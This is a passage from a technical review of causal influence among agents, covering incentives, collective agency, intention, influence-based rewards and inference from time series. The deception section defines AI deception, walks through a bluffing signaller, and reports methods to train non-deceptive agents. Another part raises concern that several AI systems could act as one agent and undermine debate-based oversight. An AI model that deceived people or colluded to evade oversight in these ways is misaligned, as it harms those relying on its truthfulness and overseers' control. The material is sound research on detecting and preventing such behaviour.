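No path leads from Ann's shirt to her utility, so if Ben's policy is fixed, she has no reason to prefer either colour. But if she announces a policy of always wearing red, Ben will wear red too. Her incentive therefore concerns her policy, which affects Ben's, rather than the shirt she wears on the day. Kenton and colleagues discuss a game with this structure, in which their algorithm wrongly labels one agent's decision as a chance event. They wrote in 2022 that a concept of incentives for several agents still had to be developed.

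### Two components or one agent

Such a concept is most clearly needed in *actor-critic* systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's score for the chosen action, and the critic's utility falls with the square of its prediction error.

Suppose a robot can push or pull a door. Pushing opens it 70% of the time and pulling 20%. The robot receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if the door opens and with probability 0.1 if it stays shut. An accurate critic gives pushing a score of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and pulling a score of 0.26, so the actor pushes. If someone rehangs the door so that the two actions swap effects, the critic's scores swap too and the actor starts to pull. If the critic's scores stayed the same despite the change, the actor would keep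 pushing.

Considered separately, neither the actor nor the critic has a control incentive on the door. The actor's utility depends only on its action and the critic's scores, so no path runs from its action through the door to its utility. The critic's scores don't affect the door in this diagram. Yet the robot as a whole tries to open the door, and it changes its behaviour when opening the door requires different actions.

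In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this case as a reason to doubt incentive analysis. A modeller might treat the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary mechanism, and conclude that the system isn't trying to affect the door or the reward. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm avoids that diagram, because it finds two agents. They also offer a simpler diagram with one agent:

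action → door → reward

In the one-agent diagram, the path through the door is obvious, so the test detects the incentive. In the two-agent diagram, a safety analyst who examined each component separately would miss it. The one-agent diagram gives the right answer, but Kenton and colleagues didn't explain what justifies merging the components.

### When a group counts as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent if we can predict what it does, including under interventions, by treating its joint behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal. The members don't need to share intentions or even know about each other.

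The formal tool is *causal abstraction*, which specifies when a simple causal model is faithful to a detailed one. The modeller defines how the detailed model's values and interventions translate into those of the simple model. To predict the result of an intervention, the modeller can either make it in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and make it in the simple model. The abstraction is valid if both methods give the same probabilities for every intervention that the translation covers.

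In the actor-critic system, the simple model leaves out the critic. If an action opens the door with probability s, and the reward has probability r₁ when the door is open and r₀ when it is shut, the critic's score for the action is

s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀

A single agent would calculate the same expected reward, so it would choose the same action as the actor whatever the door and the rewards are like. The abstraction is therefore valid. The merged agent has an incentive to control the door, even though neither component does.

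The proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly. A real critic makes errors, especially about situations it has rarely seen, so the one-agent model is then an approximation. The model also can't represent tampering with the critic's scores, because it doesn't contain them.

A common goal isn't enough to make a group one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. But two separate agents can also end up both choosing 0, since neither gains by switching alone. The one-agent model leaves out this equilibrium, so it isn't a valid abstraction. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm would wrongly merge the two agents because they share a utility. They do form one agent if each assumes the other will respond optimally to its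 choice, because both will then choose 1.

The framework can also rule out collective agency. Anything with constant utility trivially counts as an agent, so Jørgensen and colleagues require a non-trivial agent to change its behaviour under some intervention. They prove that a group whose members never adapt their policies can't form a non-trivial agent, provided that the simple model distinguishes the situations the members observe and includes only interventions that are possible in the detailed one. They studied this out of concern that several simple AI systems might together become an agent with goals that none of them has. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, the human judge relies on the debaters not acting as a single agent.

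### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how well a group approximates an agent. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but the world's total pollution harms them. Interventions such as taxes or campaigns make pollution less attractive to some citizens, and the countries' votes then settle into a new equilibrium.

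The simple model treats each country as one agent, with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learns from 1,000 interventions how to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences. The researchers compare the pollution this model predicts with the actual pollution in 500 new cases. The baseline always predicts the pollution level that would occur without an intervention.

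| Voting rule | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves** | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| **Median vote** | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| **Random dictator** | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Each figure is the sum of the five countries' average absolute errors. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility, with payments that make honest reporting each citizen's best choice. A country under this rule is exactly the assumed kind of agent, so the error of 0.062 comes only from imperfect learning. A country that uses the median vote isn't guaranteed to be that kind of agent, but it comes close.

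Under the last rule, a randomly drawn citizen decides for the whole country. After each draw, the country acts exactly like an agent with that citizen's preferences. The model still does worse than the baseline, because it has to predict a single level of pollution for each country without knowing who will be drawn. The results therefore measure whether one stable set of preferences predicts a country's behaviour, and they come from a simulation designed to be simple rather than realistic.

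### Information that hurts its owner

Agents may also want to influence what others know, or what others think they know. For a single decision-maker, more information never hurts, because the agent can ignore it. Everitt and colleagues say a variable has *value of information* if observing it before the decision would raise the agent's maximum expected utility. They prove a graphical test for this in the case of a single decision.

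In a game, information can hurt an agent if others know about it. In the standoff, the adversary does best to attack if the deterrer bluffs (a payoff of 1 instead of 0) and to refrain if the deterrer follows through (−1 instead of −1000), but it has to choose without knowing which the deterrer has chosen. Now suppose that a spy tells the adversary the deterrer's choice before the adversary moves.

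If the deterrer knows about the spy, it can predict that the adversary will attack after a bluff and refrain if the deterrer follows through. Bluffing would get the deterrer −1 and following through would get it 1, so it follows through, and the adversary gets −1. The table compares this with the adversary's utility when there is no spy and when the spy is secret. Each row is an equilibrium of the game without a spy.

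| | No spy | Secret spy | Known spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deterrer bluffs, adversary attacks** | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Both randomise** | −0.001 | 0.998 | −1 |
| **Deterrer follows through, adversary refrains** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the middle row, the deterrer follows through with probability 1/1000, which makes the adversary indifferent between attacking and refraining. With a secret spy, the adversary can attack in the 999 cases out of 1,000 where the deterrer won't follow through, and avoid disaster by refraining in the one where it will.

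A secret spy never hurts the adversary, because the deterrer's policy stays the same. A known spy never helps and often hurts. The adversary would be better off if it could credibly refuse to receive the reports, since it would no longer be possible to deter it by moving first. The deterrer, on the other hand, has a reason to make sure that the adversary is well informed. (The last column excludes non-credible threats. If the adversary could bind itself to attack whatever the spy reported, the deterrer would bluff.)

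### Intended effects and side effects

An agent's incentives depend on what an optimal policy would gain from influence, whereas its intentions depend on why it chose its actual policy. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024), an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

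In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob and the garage is worth 4, so he gains 6 from the fire and 0 from leaving the garage alone. If the payout were guaranteed anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, and Bob would have no reason to start a fire. He therefore intends to get the payout. If the destruction of the car were guaranteed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so Bob would still start the fire. Destroying the car is therefore a side effect that Bob doesn't intend, even though his action has a large influence on Alice's outcome.

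The definition covers what lawyers call direct intent. Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical test for intention is the same as the one for a control incentive. The fire has no path through the car to Bob's utility, so by this test Bob did not intend to destroy the car. Some legal standards also count side effects that were almost certain, and by those standards he may have intended it.

The full definition handles agents with more than one reason. If Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress friends and to pay less tax, she may still give even if one of these benefits is guaranteed. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if all guaranteed, would make an alternative just as good. It also limits the guarantee to circumstances in which the agent causes the outcome, so an agent can't intend something that would have happened whatever it did. Intent also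 depends on the agent's own model of the world. If a man on his way to kill his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle, he didn't intend that death.

Ward and colleagues also give a test of intention that depends only on behaviour, which is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They told GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and then stopped. When the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

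The test can also mislead, because the researcher has to describe the guaranteed outcome to a language model in words, and the words can change the model's behaviour for other reasons. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it refused when the user already had the knowledge. A more plausible explanation is that the extra sentence drew attention to the text's subject.

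### Deception

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention covers a single decision, but Ward has also worked on definitions of belief and deception for causal games. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set them out. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim is false. Agent S *deceives* agent T about a claim if three conditions hold:

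1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the claim, and it is false.
3. S doesn't believe it.

Their example is a signaller who is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. The signaller knows whether it is strong or weak, and either defends its position or retreats. A target sees this move and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and otherwise 0. The signaller gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak, plus 2 if the target doesn't attack.

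In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because the target would attack. The target is better off not attacking a signaller who defends, because 90% of signallers are strong.

When the signaller is weak, all three conditions for deception hold for the claim that it is strong. The target acts as it would if it had observed strength, and would have attacked if it had observed weakness, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller intends to prevent an attack, because if the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would rather retreat and get 3. And the signaller doesn't believe that it is strong. A strong signaller who defends also influences the target, but the target's belief is true, so the signaller isn't deceiving it.

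A signaller that always defends doesn't act differently when it is weak, so under the behavioural definition of belief it doesn't believe that it is weak either, even though it has observed its weakness. This doesn't affect the example, because deception requires only that the signaller doesn't believe the false claim. But it shows that belief in this sense is narrower than knowledge in the ordinary sense.

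The survey *AI Deception* (2025) draws on the theory of animal signals and defines deception as inducing false beliefs to secure a benefit. The causal definition explicitly adds that the deceiver must not share the false belief, so a salesperson who sincerely repeats a false claim isn't deceiving anyone.

Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways to train a signaller that doesn't deceive. One removes the arrow from the signaller's move to the target's decision during training, so that the signaller has no reason to influence the target. In the game above, the signaller learned to be honest. But in a second game, it could earn a reward only by influencing the target's decision, so it learned nothing without the arrow. Informing the target was usually the best way to earn that reward, but misleading it sometimes earned more. The other method checks each new policy for deception and rejects any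 that deceive. It produced the best honest policy in both games, because it allowed the signaller to inform the target but not to mislead it. The researchers checked every possible situation and assumed that the target's policy was fixed, which is feasible in games this small but would be much harder in realistic ones.

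## Measuring influence by comparing alternative actions

A graph can show that one agent affects another, but not by how much. To measure the influence of an action, researchers compare what follows it with what would have followed a different action. They may look at another agent's next action, its later states or the whole team's reward. Most of these measures come from reinforcement learning, where an agent can earn extra reward for having influence.

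### How far one action shifts another

Suppose A goes left or right with equal probability. B sees A's move and then goes left with probability 0.9 if A went left and 0.3 if A went right. The difference between these probabilities is 0.6. Someone who hadn't seen A's move would expect B to go left with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, which also happens to be 0.6.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far B's probabilities after A's actual move are from this average. They use the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which compares two sets of probabilities P and Q for the same options:

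D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. The influence of A's action a on B in situation s is then

influence of a = Σ P(b | a, s) × ln(P(b | a, s) / P(b | s))

where the sum is over B's possible actions b. P(b | s) is the average over the actions a′ that A might have taken:

P(b | s) = Σ P(b | a′, s) × P(a′ | s)

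In the example, the two moves have these influences:

A goes left: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226

A goes right: 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) ≈ 0.184

Their average is 0.205 nats. If B always copied A, it would be ln 2, or about 0.693.

Unlike the plain difference, the divergence works for any number of actions without requiring the analyst to pick two to compare. But it also depends on how often A takes each action, as the table shows by varying A's behavior while keeping B's responses the same in every row.

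| How often A goes left | Influence of going left | Influence of going right | Average | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.226 | 0.184 | 0.205 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.015 | 0.724 | 0.086 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 0 | never happens | 0 | 0.6 |

If A nearly always goes left, B's usual behaviour is already a response to that, so B's behaviour changes much only when A goes right. If A never goes right, the measured influence is zero, even though B would respond to a move to the right.

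### When the average is mutual information

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable helps to predict another. It equals the average influence if the analyst weights each action by how often A takes it. Since P(a) × P(b | a) = P(a, b), with the situation held fixed,

Σ P(a) × D(P(b | a)‖P(b)) = Σ P(a, b) × ln(P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

The right-hand side is the definition of mutual information. It stays the same if a and b swap places, so it doesn't show which agent influenced which.

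Mutual information measures causal influence only if A moves before B and no uncontrolled common cause affects both. The speeds of the two robots in the rain have a mutual information of about 0.285 nats, more than A and B have in the left-right case, although neither robot affects the other. It falls to zero once the analyst holds the weather fixed. Jaques and colleagues therefore hold fixed what B observes and remembers. They reward agents for the influence of each action rather than the average influence, because this makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions mattered.

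### Training agents to be influential

Jaques and colleagues rewarded each agent with a weighted sum of its game reward and its influence on other agents. Five agents played two games in which each apple is worth a point to whoever collects it. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if agents clean a river, but an agent can't collect apples while cleaning. In *Harvest*, apples regrow more slowly when fewer apples are nearby, so picking them too fast ruins the supply.

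The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training. The comparison method penalises unequal rewards, which requires agents to see each other's rewards.

| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own game reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through actions, estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

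All three influence rewards improved on the standard method, but none beat the penalty for unequal rewards in both games. The figures come from the best settings found in a search, with five runs each. The researchers excluded Harvest runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples, because the supply is easier to preserve with one fewer picker.

In one Cleanup run, only one agent had the influence reward. It learned to move only when it was going after an apple. If it moved, a nearby agent that couldn't see the apple had reason to go the same way, and if it stood still, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare these signals to the waggle dance of bees.

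The signal depends on the influencer's policy as well as its action, because its movement is informative only if the influencer stays still when it sees no apple. If someone forced it to move when it saw no apple, the other agent would respond the same way, and the influencer would earn the same influence reward for a false signal.

In a simpler test, one agent was stuck in a box and the other could either let it out or eat apples. An agent rewarded only for the apples it ate never opened the box. With the influence reward, it opened the box in 88% of runs.

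### Situations that allow influence

An agent may have a lot of influence in one place and none in another. A robot can hold up another on a narrow pavement, but not from the next street. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, study a robot arm that can move an object only when it is close enough. They suppose that the arm chooses its action uniformly at random, and calculate how much information the action gives about the object's next state:

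influence in state s = I(action; object's next state | s)

Here I stands for mutual information. The random choice is an intervention, so nothing else can influence both the action and the object. It also removes the effect of habit, so in the left-right case this measure is 0.205 even if A normally goes left every time.

Seitzer and colleagues prove that if choosing actions at random reveals no influence in a state, no other policy will reveal any. But their measure rates states rather than individual actions, so if a robot arm is next to an object and moves away, it still counts influence, because a different action would have moved the object.

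To estimate the influence, they trained a neural network to predict the object's next state and compared its predictions for 64 random actions. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the measure scored 0.97 at separating states with influence from states without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector of physical contact scored 0.79. Within 2,000 attempts, an arm rewarded only for influence learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air.

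*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to teams. Each agent earns the team's reward plus a bonus for its influence on each teammate's next state. In simulations where three to five predators chase prey that follow a fixed policy, this reward worked better than Jaques and colleagues' reward. The predators did worse when the researchers estimated influence using actions from past records instead of uniformly random ones.

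### Effect on the team's outcome

*Difference rewards* measure an agent's effect on what the team achieves. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) defines agent A's difference reward as

D = G − G without A

where G is the team's reward. If 100 robots deliver 480 parcels, and the total would be 475 without A's contribution, then A's difference reward is 5. Nothing A does changes the second term, so any action that raises D raises G by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from the other 99 robots, whose deliveries count in both terms.

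Researchers often replace an agent's action with a default one, such as standing still, instead of removing the agent. According to *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), a suitable default can be hard to choose. Jaques and colleagues instead average over the agent's own policy. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws the default from the agent's past actions, which works even if the possible actions are continuous, such as steering angles.

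Comparing an agent's action with an artificial alternative can distort the estimate of its influence. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), agents responsible for different regions pass their findings to another agent, which writes the final report. The researchers estimated an agent's contribution by leaving out its findings and regenerating the report. But the estimate also depended on how well the report-writing agent coped with missing input, which it didn't face in normal use. A single reward shared by all the agents worked well without this calculation.

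Difference rewards can also miss influence entirely. As *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication* (2020) explains, they change one agent's action while holding the others' actions constant. Suppose the left-right case has food on the left, and the team gets a reward of 1 if B goes there. With B's action fixed, A's move doesn't affect the team's reward, so A's difference reward is 0. If B can respond to A, the team's expected reward is 0.9 when A goes left and 0.3 when A goes right. The difference reward therefore measures A's direct effect on the team but not its total effect.

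*Influence Based Reward Shaping Without A Heuristic* (Gonzalez, Iyer and Tumer, 2025) gives the example of a drone that can sense a target and a rover that can't. Only the rover's distance from the target counts towards the team's reward. The trained drone led the rover to the target in all 50 runs, but when the researchers froze the drone, the rover stayed near the start. An ordinary difference reward would be zero for the drone, because removing the drone from the recorded run leaves the rover's path unchanged.

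An *indirect difference reward* removes both an agent and the teammates it influenced. This gives the drone credit for guiding the rover, but also for anything the rover would have achieved alone. It also requires a rule for deciding who influenced whom. Earlier work used distance. Gonzalez and colleagues propose applying a threshold to Jaques and colleagues' measure, but they haven't yet trained agents this way.

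### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a measure of an agent's influence on its teammates with a check on whether the team is doing well. During training, it calculates the agent's extra reward in four steps.

1. Take a moment from play. Keep the state and the other agents' actions the same, and replace the agent's action with each of 64 alternatives.
2. Use a learned model of the environment to simulate three steps after the actual action and after each alternative. From the second step on, all agents follow their current policies, so they can respond to what has changed.
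3. Measure how far each teammate's simulated future after the actual action is from its future after each alternative, for example in position or health. Average over the alternatives, teammates and steps.
4. Multiply this score by a *gate* between 0 and 1, which is higher when the team is doing better than expected.

The gate depends on the team's *advantage*, which compares the reward and the new state's value with the value of the old state:

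advantage = reward + γ × value of new state − value of old state

Here γ discounts future rewards, and a state's value is the total future reward that the team can expect from it. If the advantage is average for the current stage of training, the gate is 0.5. One standard deviation above or below average, it is about 0.73 or 0.27. The agent's extra reward is

extra reward = 0.05 × gate × influence score

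The simulations and the extra reward are only for training, so they don't slow down the finished agents.

Yu and colleagues tested MAGIC on three simple movement tasks and six combat tasks from the video game StarCraft. The table shows average results from five runs per task. The movement tasks have different scoring scales, but a higher score is always better.

| Task | No influence reward | Jaques and colleagues | Du and colleagues | MAGIC |
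|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 34.1 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 57.6 |
| Cooperative navigation | −24.5 | −23.9 | −22.8 | −18.8 |
| Mixed cooperation and competition | −2.3 | −1.3 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| StarCraft, average win rate | 73.3% | not tested | 78.1% | 86.0% |

Yu and colleagues report an average improvement of 26.9% over Du and colleagues' method on the movement tasks. The mixed task contributes most to this average, with a gain of 36.4%, but its score rose only from −1.1 to −0.7. The StarCraft results are easier to interpret. The average gain there is about eight percentage points, with the largest gains on some of the harder maps.

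Both main parts of the design helped. In predator-prey, the score fell from 57.6 to 47.3 without the gate and to 41.8 when the simulation covered only one step.

### Influence that harms its target

A measure of influence should count harm, because an agent that blocks another influences it. Counting harm becomes a problem when the measure is used as a reward. Suppose B's food is on the right in the left-right case. By going left, A lowers B's chance of finding it from an average of 40% to 10%. If the food is on the left, the same move raises B's chance from 60% to 90%. A's influence is 0.226 nats in both cases. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore object that Jaques and colleagues' method can reward an agent for hindering its teammates. The objection also applies to Du and colleagues' method, which doesn't check whether influence helps.

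Jaques and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue that influence through messages avoids it. Listeners learn from their own game reward, so they should learn to ignore messages that don't help them. Across 100 training set-ups per game, agents that were more open to influence tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But the set-ups had different learning settings, and good settings could have made agents better at both using messages and collecting apples. Jaques and colleagues also note that their argument assumes repeated interaction, because a speaker who lies only once has no future influence to lose.

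MAGIC's gate reduces the reward for harmful influence but never removes it completely. All agents share the gate, so an agent that hinders a teammate can still earn a sizeable reward if the others happen to do well at that moment. Yu and colleagues also tried a separate gate for each agent, based on how its action compared with the alternatives. This did no better, scoring 55.9 in predator-prey compared with 57.6 for the shared gate.

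Influence can also benefit the team without benefiting the influenced agent. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents to value the group's total reward in Cleanup, some agents ended up with nothing in every solution that scored more than 20 points. To detect harm to B, a measure has to compare B's expected utility after each of A's actions. Jaques and colleagues suggest something similar as a way for agents to develop a form of empathy.

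### Influence that cancels out

Suppose B carries a parcel half the time. It copies A's move when carrying one and does the opposite when not. Averaged over both situations, B goes left half the time whatever A does, so the plain difference and the divergence are both zero. Measured separately in each situation, the plain difference is 1 in one and −1 in the other, and the divergence is 0.693 nats in both.

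Jaques and colleagues' measure detects this influence because it holds B's observations fixed. Du and colleagues' formula holds only A's state fixed, so it could miss the influence if A's state doesn't include B's parcel. Difference rewards can also cancel: if A's move raises the team's reward by 1 when B has a parcel and lowers it by 1 otherwise, the average is zero. MAGIC averages distances, which can't be negative, so opposite changes don't cancel.

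Except for the indirect difference reward, all of these measures change one agent at a time, so they would also miss coupled influence, such as that of the two robots parked in the same doorway. The same problem makes it hard to divide blame among agents.

### A wrong model of the other agent

Suppose A believes that B goes left with probability 0.9 or 0.3, depending on A's move, but B ignores A and goes left with probability 0.6. A will calculate an average influence of 0.205 nats when the true figure is zero. To limit such errors, Jaques and colleagues had their agents estimate their influence only on agents they could see. Seitzer and colleagues found that neural networks sometimes failed to learn how an action affects an object, which could make an agent underestimate its influence.

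Random variation also tends to inflate estimates, because the divergence can't be negative. If B chooses at random and happens to go left in 6 of 10 trials after A goes left and in 4 of 10 after A goes right, the estimated influence is 0.02 nats instead of zero. Gonzalez and colleagues raise a related concern about tasks where agents rarely earn any reward. The agents act almost randomly early in training, and an influence reward may reinforce this random behavior instead of coordination.

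Yu and colleagues added noise to MAGIC's model in one StarCraft task. With an accurate model, the team won 95.6% of games. When the noise nearly quadrupled the prediction error, the team still won 91.5%, because the model still usually distinguished actions with large effects from those with small ones. With the most noise, the model was barely better than chance at this, and the win rate fell to 82.4%, lower than the 90.5% achieved by training without any influence reward.

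### Effects that appear late

A predator that steps aside may have no immediate effect on a teammate but may let it reach a better position several steps later. Yu and colleagues prove that their measure gives zero for such an action if it covers only the next step. Covering more steps can reveal the effect, but errors in the model also accumulate.

The table shows win rates on one StarCraft map, both normally and when the researchers delayed the team's reward.

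| Steps simulated | No added delay | Delay of 4 | Delay of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence reward | 54.8% | 35.5% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 83.4% | 68.2% | 26.5% |
| 5 | 80.5% | 75.6% | 33.4% |
| 8 | 68.4% | 76.4% | 39.5% |
| 10 | 62.5% | 68.5% | 31.2% |

With longer delays, simulating more steps worked better, but only up to eight steps. This is indirect evidence about late influence, because the researchers delayed the reward rather than the teammates' responses.

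Longer simulations still miss any change in the other agents' policies. MAGIC simulates teammates with their current policies fixed, so it measures the effect of a post-policy intervention. If A starts sending false signals, B may follow them at first and later learn to ignore A. A simulation with B's current policy would show the immediate response but not the later change.

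## Inferring influence from records of behaviour

To compare an agent's action with its alternatives, researchers need either control over the agent or a model of how the others respond. Researchers who study wild animals, traders in a market or another company's AI agents often have only *time series*, records of what each agent did at successive moments. Some methods for finding influence in these records test whether agent A's past behaviour helps to predict agent B's future behaviour. Another method tests whether an analyst can reconstruct A's behaviour from B's record.

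### Prediction as a sign of influence

The economist Clive Granger proposed the best-known test in 1969. As Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, define it, A *Granger-causes* B if A's past makes predictions of B's next value more accurate than B's own past does alone:

Var(B next | past of B, past of A) < Var(B next | past of B)

Var is the variance that remains given the terms after the bar. The inequality must also hold when the analyst conditions both sides on the past of any other recorded series. In practice, the analyst fits one regression that predicts B from its own recent values and another that also uses A's, then checks whether the second improves the fit by more than chance would explain.

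*Transfer entropy*, which *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) traces to work by Schreiber in 2000, replaces variance with entropy, a measure of uncertainty written H. In its simplest form,

T(A → B) = H(B next | B now) − H(B next | B now, A now)

Transfer entropy is the mutual information between agent A's present behaviour and agent B's future behaviour, conditional on B's present behaviour. Unlike ordinary mutual information, it has a direction, and it detects kinds of dependence that a linear regression would miss. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) extends it to agents that exchange text, using language models to measure how meaning passes from one to the other.

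### A storm that crosses the city

A common cause can make both tests give a wrong result, especially if it reaches one agent before the other. Suppose the two delivery robots work in different districts. Each hour there is a 30% chance of rain over A's district, independently of other hours, and the same rain reaches B's district an hour later. As before, a robot is slow if it is raining on it or if its battery is low, which happens 10% of the time. Neither robot affects the other.

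B is slow in 37% of all hours, and it would still be slow in 37% if an engineer made A drive slowly every hour. Yet in the records, B is slow in 83% of the hours that follow a slow hour for A and in only 10% of those that follow a fast one. B's own past does not help predict its speed. If slow counts as 1 and fast as 0, knowing A's last speed lowers the variance of B's next speed from 0.233 to 0.109. The transfer entropy is 0.285 nats from A to B and zero from B to A. An analyst with only these records would conclude that A influences B and not the reverse.

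If the record includes the weather over A's district, A's speed adds nothing to the prediction and the error disappears. The usual versions of both tests therefore assume that no unrecorded common cause exists. Butler and colleagues describe newer algorithms that can mark a pair of series as sharing a hidden cause, but these need much more computation and can't identify the cause.

The record also has to be detailed enough for the analyst to tell which action came first. If the robots react to each other within seconds but the log has one entry per minute, cause and effect appear in the same entry.

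### When the effect already contains the cause

Prediction tests can also miss real influence. Butler and colleagues give an example with two variables, where x influences y but y doesn't influence x:

next x = 3.9x(1 − x)

next y = 3.7y(1 − y − 0.2x)

Suppose y goes from 0.5 to 0.74. The only unknown left in the second equation is x, which must have been 0.5. The first equation then gives 0.975 for the next x, and the second gives 0.178 for the next y. Someone who has never seen x can therefore predict y perfectly from two values of y, and could learn to do so from a long record without knowing the equations. Since x's record can't improve a perfect prediction, a Granger test would find no influence of x on y. (Butler and colleagues use the example to argue that the test would find influence from y to x. A test with an accurate model would not, because x's own past already predicts x perfectly.)

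In the example, x helps to produce y, so the record of y contains a trace of x, but not vice versa. *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (Sugihara, May and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with weather and fish. Weather affects fish populations, so an analyst may be able to estimate the weather from fish counts, but not fish counts from the weather. To test whether A influences B, the paper's method therefore estimates A from B's record.

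They wanted a method that did not rely on correlation, because correlation can be absent even when influence is present. In one of their simulations, two species affect each other at every step. The two populations rise and fall together for a while, then move in opposite directions, and their correlation over 1,000 steps is only 0.005.

### Convergent cross mapping

An ecologist with weekly counts of predators and prey can use *convergent cross mapping*, a five-step method, to test whether the prey influence the predators.

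1. **Rebuild the system's state from the predators' record.** For each week, list the number of predators and one or more earlier counts. If there are 8 predators this week and there were 7 last week, the state is (8, 7). The earlier count distinguishes a growing population from a shrinking one. Takens' theorem, a result about deterministic systems, says that enough lagged values of one variable generally identify the state of the whole system, including variables that nobody measured.
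2. **Find similar states.** Search the rest of the record for the closest matches. With two values per state, the method uses three matches.
3. **Estimate the prey.** Average the prey counts from the matching weeks, giving closer matches more weight. The weights are proportional to exp(−distance / distance of the closest match).
4. **Check the estimates.** Do this for every week and calculate the correlation between the estimated and actual numbers of prey.
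5. **Add data.** Repeat the procedure with longer stretches of the record. If the prey influence the predators, the correlation should rise towards a plateau.

For the state (8, 7), the matches might look like this:

| Predators that week, and the week before | Distance | Weight | Prey that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7 | 1 | 0.67 | 20 |
| 8, 9 | 2 | 0.24 | 24 |
| 8, 4 | 3 | 0.09 | 30 |

The estimate is 0.67 × 20 + 0.24 × 24 + 0.09 × 30, or about 22 prey. To test whether the predators influence the prey, the ecologist swaps the two records.

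The last step, which gives the method its name, is meant to distinguish influence from correlation. A longer record contains closer matches, which improve the estimates if the state of the predators determines the number of prey. If the two merely correlate, the estimates should soon stop improving. Sugihara and colleagues simulated two fish populations that shared an environment but did not interact. The populations correlated, but cross mapping between them did not converge. The researchers found the same in Californian catches of sardines and anchovies. Neither record helped to estimate the other, but both contained information about sea temperature.

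### Predators and prey in a dish

*Didinium* is a single-celled predator of *Paramecium*, another single-celled organism. In experiments from the 1970s, Veilleux found conditions in which both populations kept cycling in a laboratory dish, and counted them every 12 hours. Sugihara and colleagues dropped the first ten counts, leaving about 60, and represented each state with three lagged values.

Each species' record gave good estimates of the other species, and the estimates improved with more data, so the method correctly found influence in both directions. The *Paramecium* record gave better estimates of *Didinium* than the reverse, which Sugihara and colleagues took to mean that the predators affected the prey more strongly. They also ran four Granger-type tests on the same data, and only the one based on conditional mutual information, the quantity behind transfer entropy, gave the right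 answer.

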